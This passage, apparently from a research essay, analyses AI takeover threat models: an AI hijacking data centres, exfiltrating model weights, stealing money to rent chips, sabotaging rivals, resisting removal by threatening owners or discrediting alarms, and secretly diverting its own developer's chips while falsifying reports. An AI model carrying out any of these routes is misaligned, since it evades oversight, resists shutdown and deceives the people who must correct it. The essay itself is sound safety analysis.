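In this example, captured computers affect when a takeoff happens, but not whether it happens. They could matter more if AI progress only starts to speed itself up above a certain scale, for instance if a developer must train one very large model before AI can do research unaided. A developer just below that scale could reach it by hacking, but also by waiting or renting more chips, so a rival only a few months behind might get there at about the same time.

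Renting has limits too. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI data centres and equipment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that production of computing power couldn't grow much faster without dramatic economic changes. But the leading developers don't own or use most AI chips, so a developer could still grow quickly by outbidding other users. Hacking instead would save it money and perhaps a year or two of waiting.

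### How long an attacker could keep the computers

The benefit also depends on how long the AI keeps the computers. If an AI tripled its research speed and went unnoticed for 14 days, Mandiant's median detection time for 2025, it would do six weeks of research in two. That four-week gain is less than the usual gap between leading developers. To gain a year at the same speed, the AI would have to keep the computers for six months.

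Once owners noticed the hack, they could disconnect the machines from the network, cut the power, and rebuild the software from clean copies. Infosecurity Magazine lists similar advice from the NCSC, which says organisations should be able to isolate and restore compromised systems while keeping critical services running. An AI can't easily stop someone from pulling out a cable, though it might interfere with alarms, door locks or messages between staff.

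Shutdowns are expensive. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a data centre with 100,000 of them loses $4.8 million each day it is off. If the five largest owners switched off all their AI chips, they would lose about $510 million a day in rent, which is less than a fifth of what the industry spends each day on AI equipment and buildings. Companies that depend on AI services would lose much more, and some training runs would have to restart from their last saved copy. Most banks and hospitals run their essential systems on ordinary servers, which owners could leave on if they were sure the intruder was only on the AI chips.

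At first, a company would probably have only a strange alarm to suggest that an AI had taken over some of its machines. Shutting down would cost $4.8 million a day, even if the manager thought there was only a 1% chance of a real takeover. If an AI had taken 5% of the machines and nobody could tell which ones, the company might have to rebuild all of them. The harm from a real takeover would fall mostly on other people, so the company has less reason to shut down than society would want. Governments could change this by agreeing beforehand who orders a shutdown and who pays for it.

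An AI that had spread widely would be hard to remove completely. If it had copies at 1,000 sites and each owner had a 99% chance of finding and removing the copy there, an average of ten copies would survive. If the sites were equally powerful, those ten would have only 1% of the AI's earlier computing power. The AI could hide and try again later, which is a serious danger, but its research would no longer be faster. To keep its speed, it would have to prevent most owners from acting, for example by threatening to destroy their data or by persuading them that the alarms were false.

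### Stolen models

Hackers can also change who leads in AI without capturing any computing power, most simply by copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Copying a one-terabyte model would take a little over two hours at one gigabit a second. At 10 megabits a second, about as much as two high-quality video streams use, it would take just over nine days, which is still less than the median time Mandiant reports before an intrusion is discovered. Thirteen H100s, with 80 GB of memory each, could hold the model, though it would need a few more to run well.

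Stealing the leading AI model would take the thief from months or years behind to level with the leader in about a week, but the best AI in the world would be no better than before. If anything, the theft would shrink any single system's lead, which would make it harder for one AI to take over. The danger is that the thief could remove the model's safeguards, and the victim couldn't recall the stolen copy.

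Stolen research could do more for overall progress. Each leading developer keeps some of its training methods secret, and a thief who had the secrets of several could use them together to train a better model than any one company had made. Files describing these methods are far smaller than a model's weights, so they would be easier to copy unnoticed. The thief would still need a lot of computing power to train the model, and this would work best for someone already close to the leading developers in capability.

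### Stolen money

An AI that wanted chips might do better to steal money and rent them than to hack PCs. At $2 an hour per chip, $1 billion would rent 57,000 H100s for a year, with slightly more theoretical computing power than ten million PCs. The chips would also have fast links between them, and the AI would look like a paying customer to the cloud company.

Thefts of this size have happened. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. AI also has some of the skills. Epoch AI describes an Anthropic test based on 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. The AI model Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability in the test. Those flaws were already known, and a thief would also have to launder the money and pass a cloud company's checks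 on new customers. But a thief who rents computers doesn't have to keep control of millions of hacked ones.

Even so, $1 billion would add only about 3% to OpenAI's computing power. Stolen money, like stolen models, helps someone with few resources the most.

### Sabotage

An attacker could also extend its lead by slowing its rivals. It could delete their data, damage their chips by interfering with the cooling, or make small changes to their training software so that their experiments give misleading results. Those software changes might go unnoticed for months, because AI experiments often fail for ordinary reasons.

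Suppose a developer is four months ahead and halts every rival's work for six months. Its lead grows to ten months, but its own AI improves no faster than before, and the world's AI research slows down. Sabotage therefore doesn't cause a fast takeoff. It could give one developer enough time alone to attempt a takeover that would have been too risky with strong rivals, or to go through a takeoff that was already coming. The attacker would also have to choose its targets carefully, because OpenAI, Anthropic and many others rent from the same few cloud companies, and an attack on one of those companies could disable the chips the attacker uses.

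### Which versions of the argument survive

An AI could not become vastly more intelligent within hours by spreading across the world's personal computers, which is the oldest version of this scenario. PCs have too little of the right kind of computing power, and their connections are too slow. An AI could still use them to hide, launch attacks and do many small jobs.

Dai's version is stronger because it is about computing centres. Control of computing power could plausibly change hands suddenly, since a few companies own most of it and a lead of months can decide whether an attack on them succeeds. A jump in AI ability at the same moment is less plausible. Taking every AI chip in the world would give a leading developer's AI less than nine times as much computing power, and turning that into a better AI would take weeks or months, during which the owners could switch the chips off.

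The most likely way for hacking to give one group a sudden jump is for a newcomer to steal a model and capture a data centre. The newcomer could then advance faster than anyone else, but it would mostly be reaching a level that others had already reached.

The scenario that is hardest to dismiss involves much less hacking. An AI at a leading company already runs on more than a million chips well suited to it. If it took control of its developer's systems, it could switch chips from serving customers to doing its own research and falsify the reports people read. It would not have to break into a second company, cope with unfamiliar machines or explain a rise in electricity use. If 30% of the company's chips had been doing research, the AI could more than triple that number. The July 2026 incident showed that models can break out of their developer's test environment without anyone there noticing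 in time. If advances in AI were already speeding up AI research, the AI could speed it up further when people most needed to slow it down.
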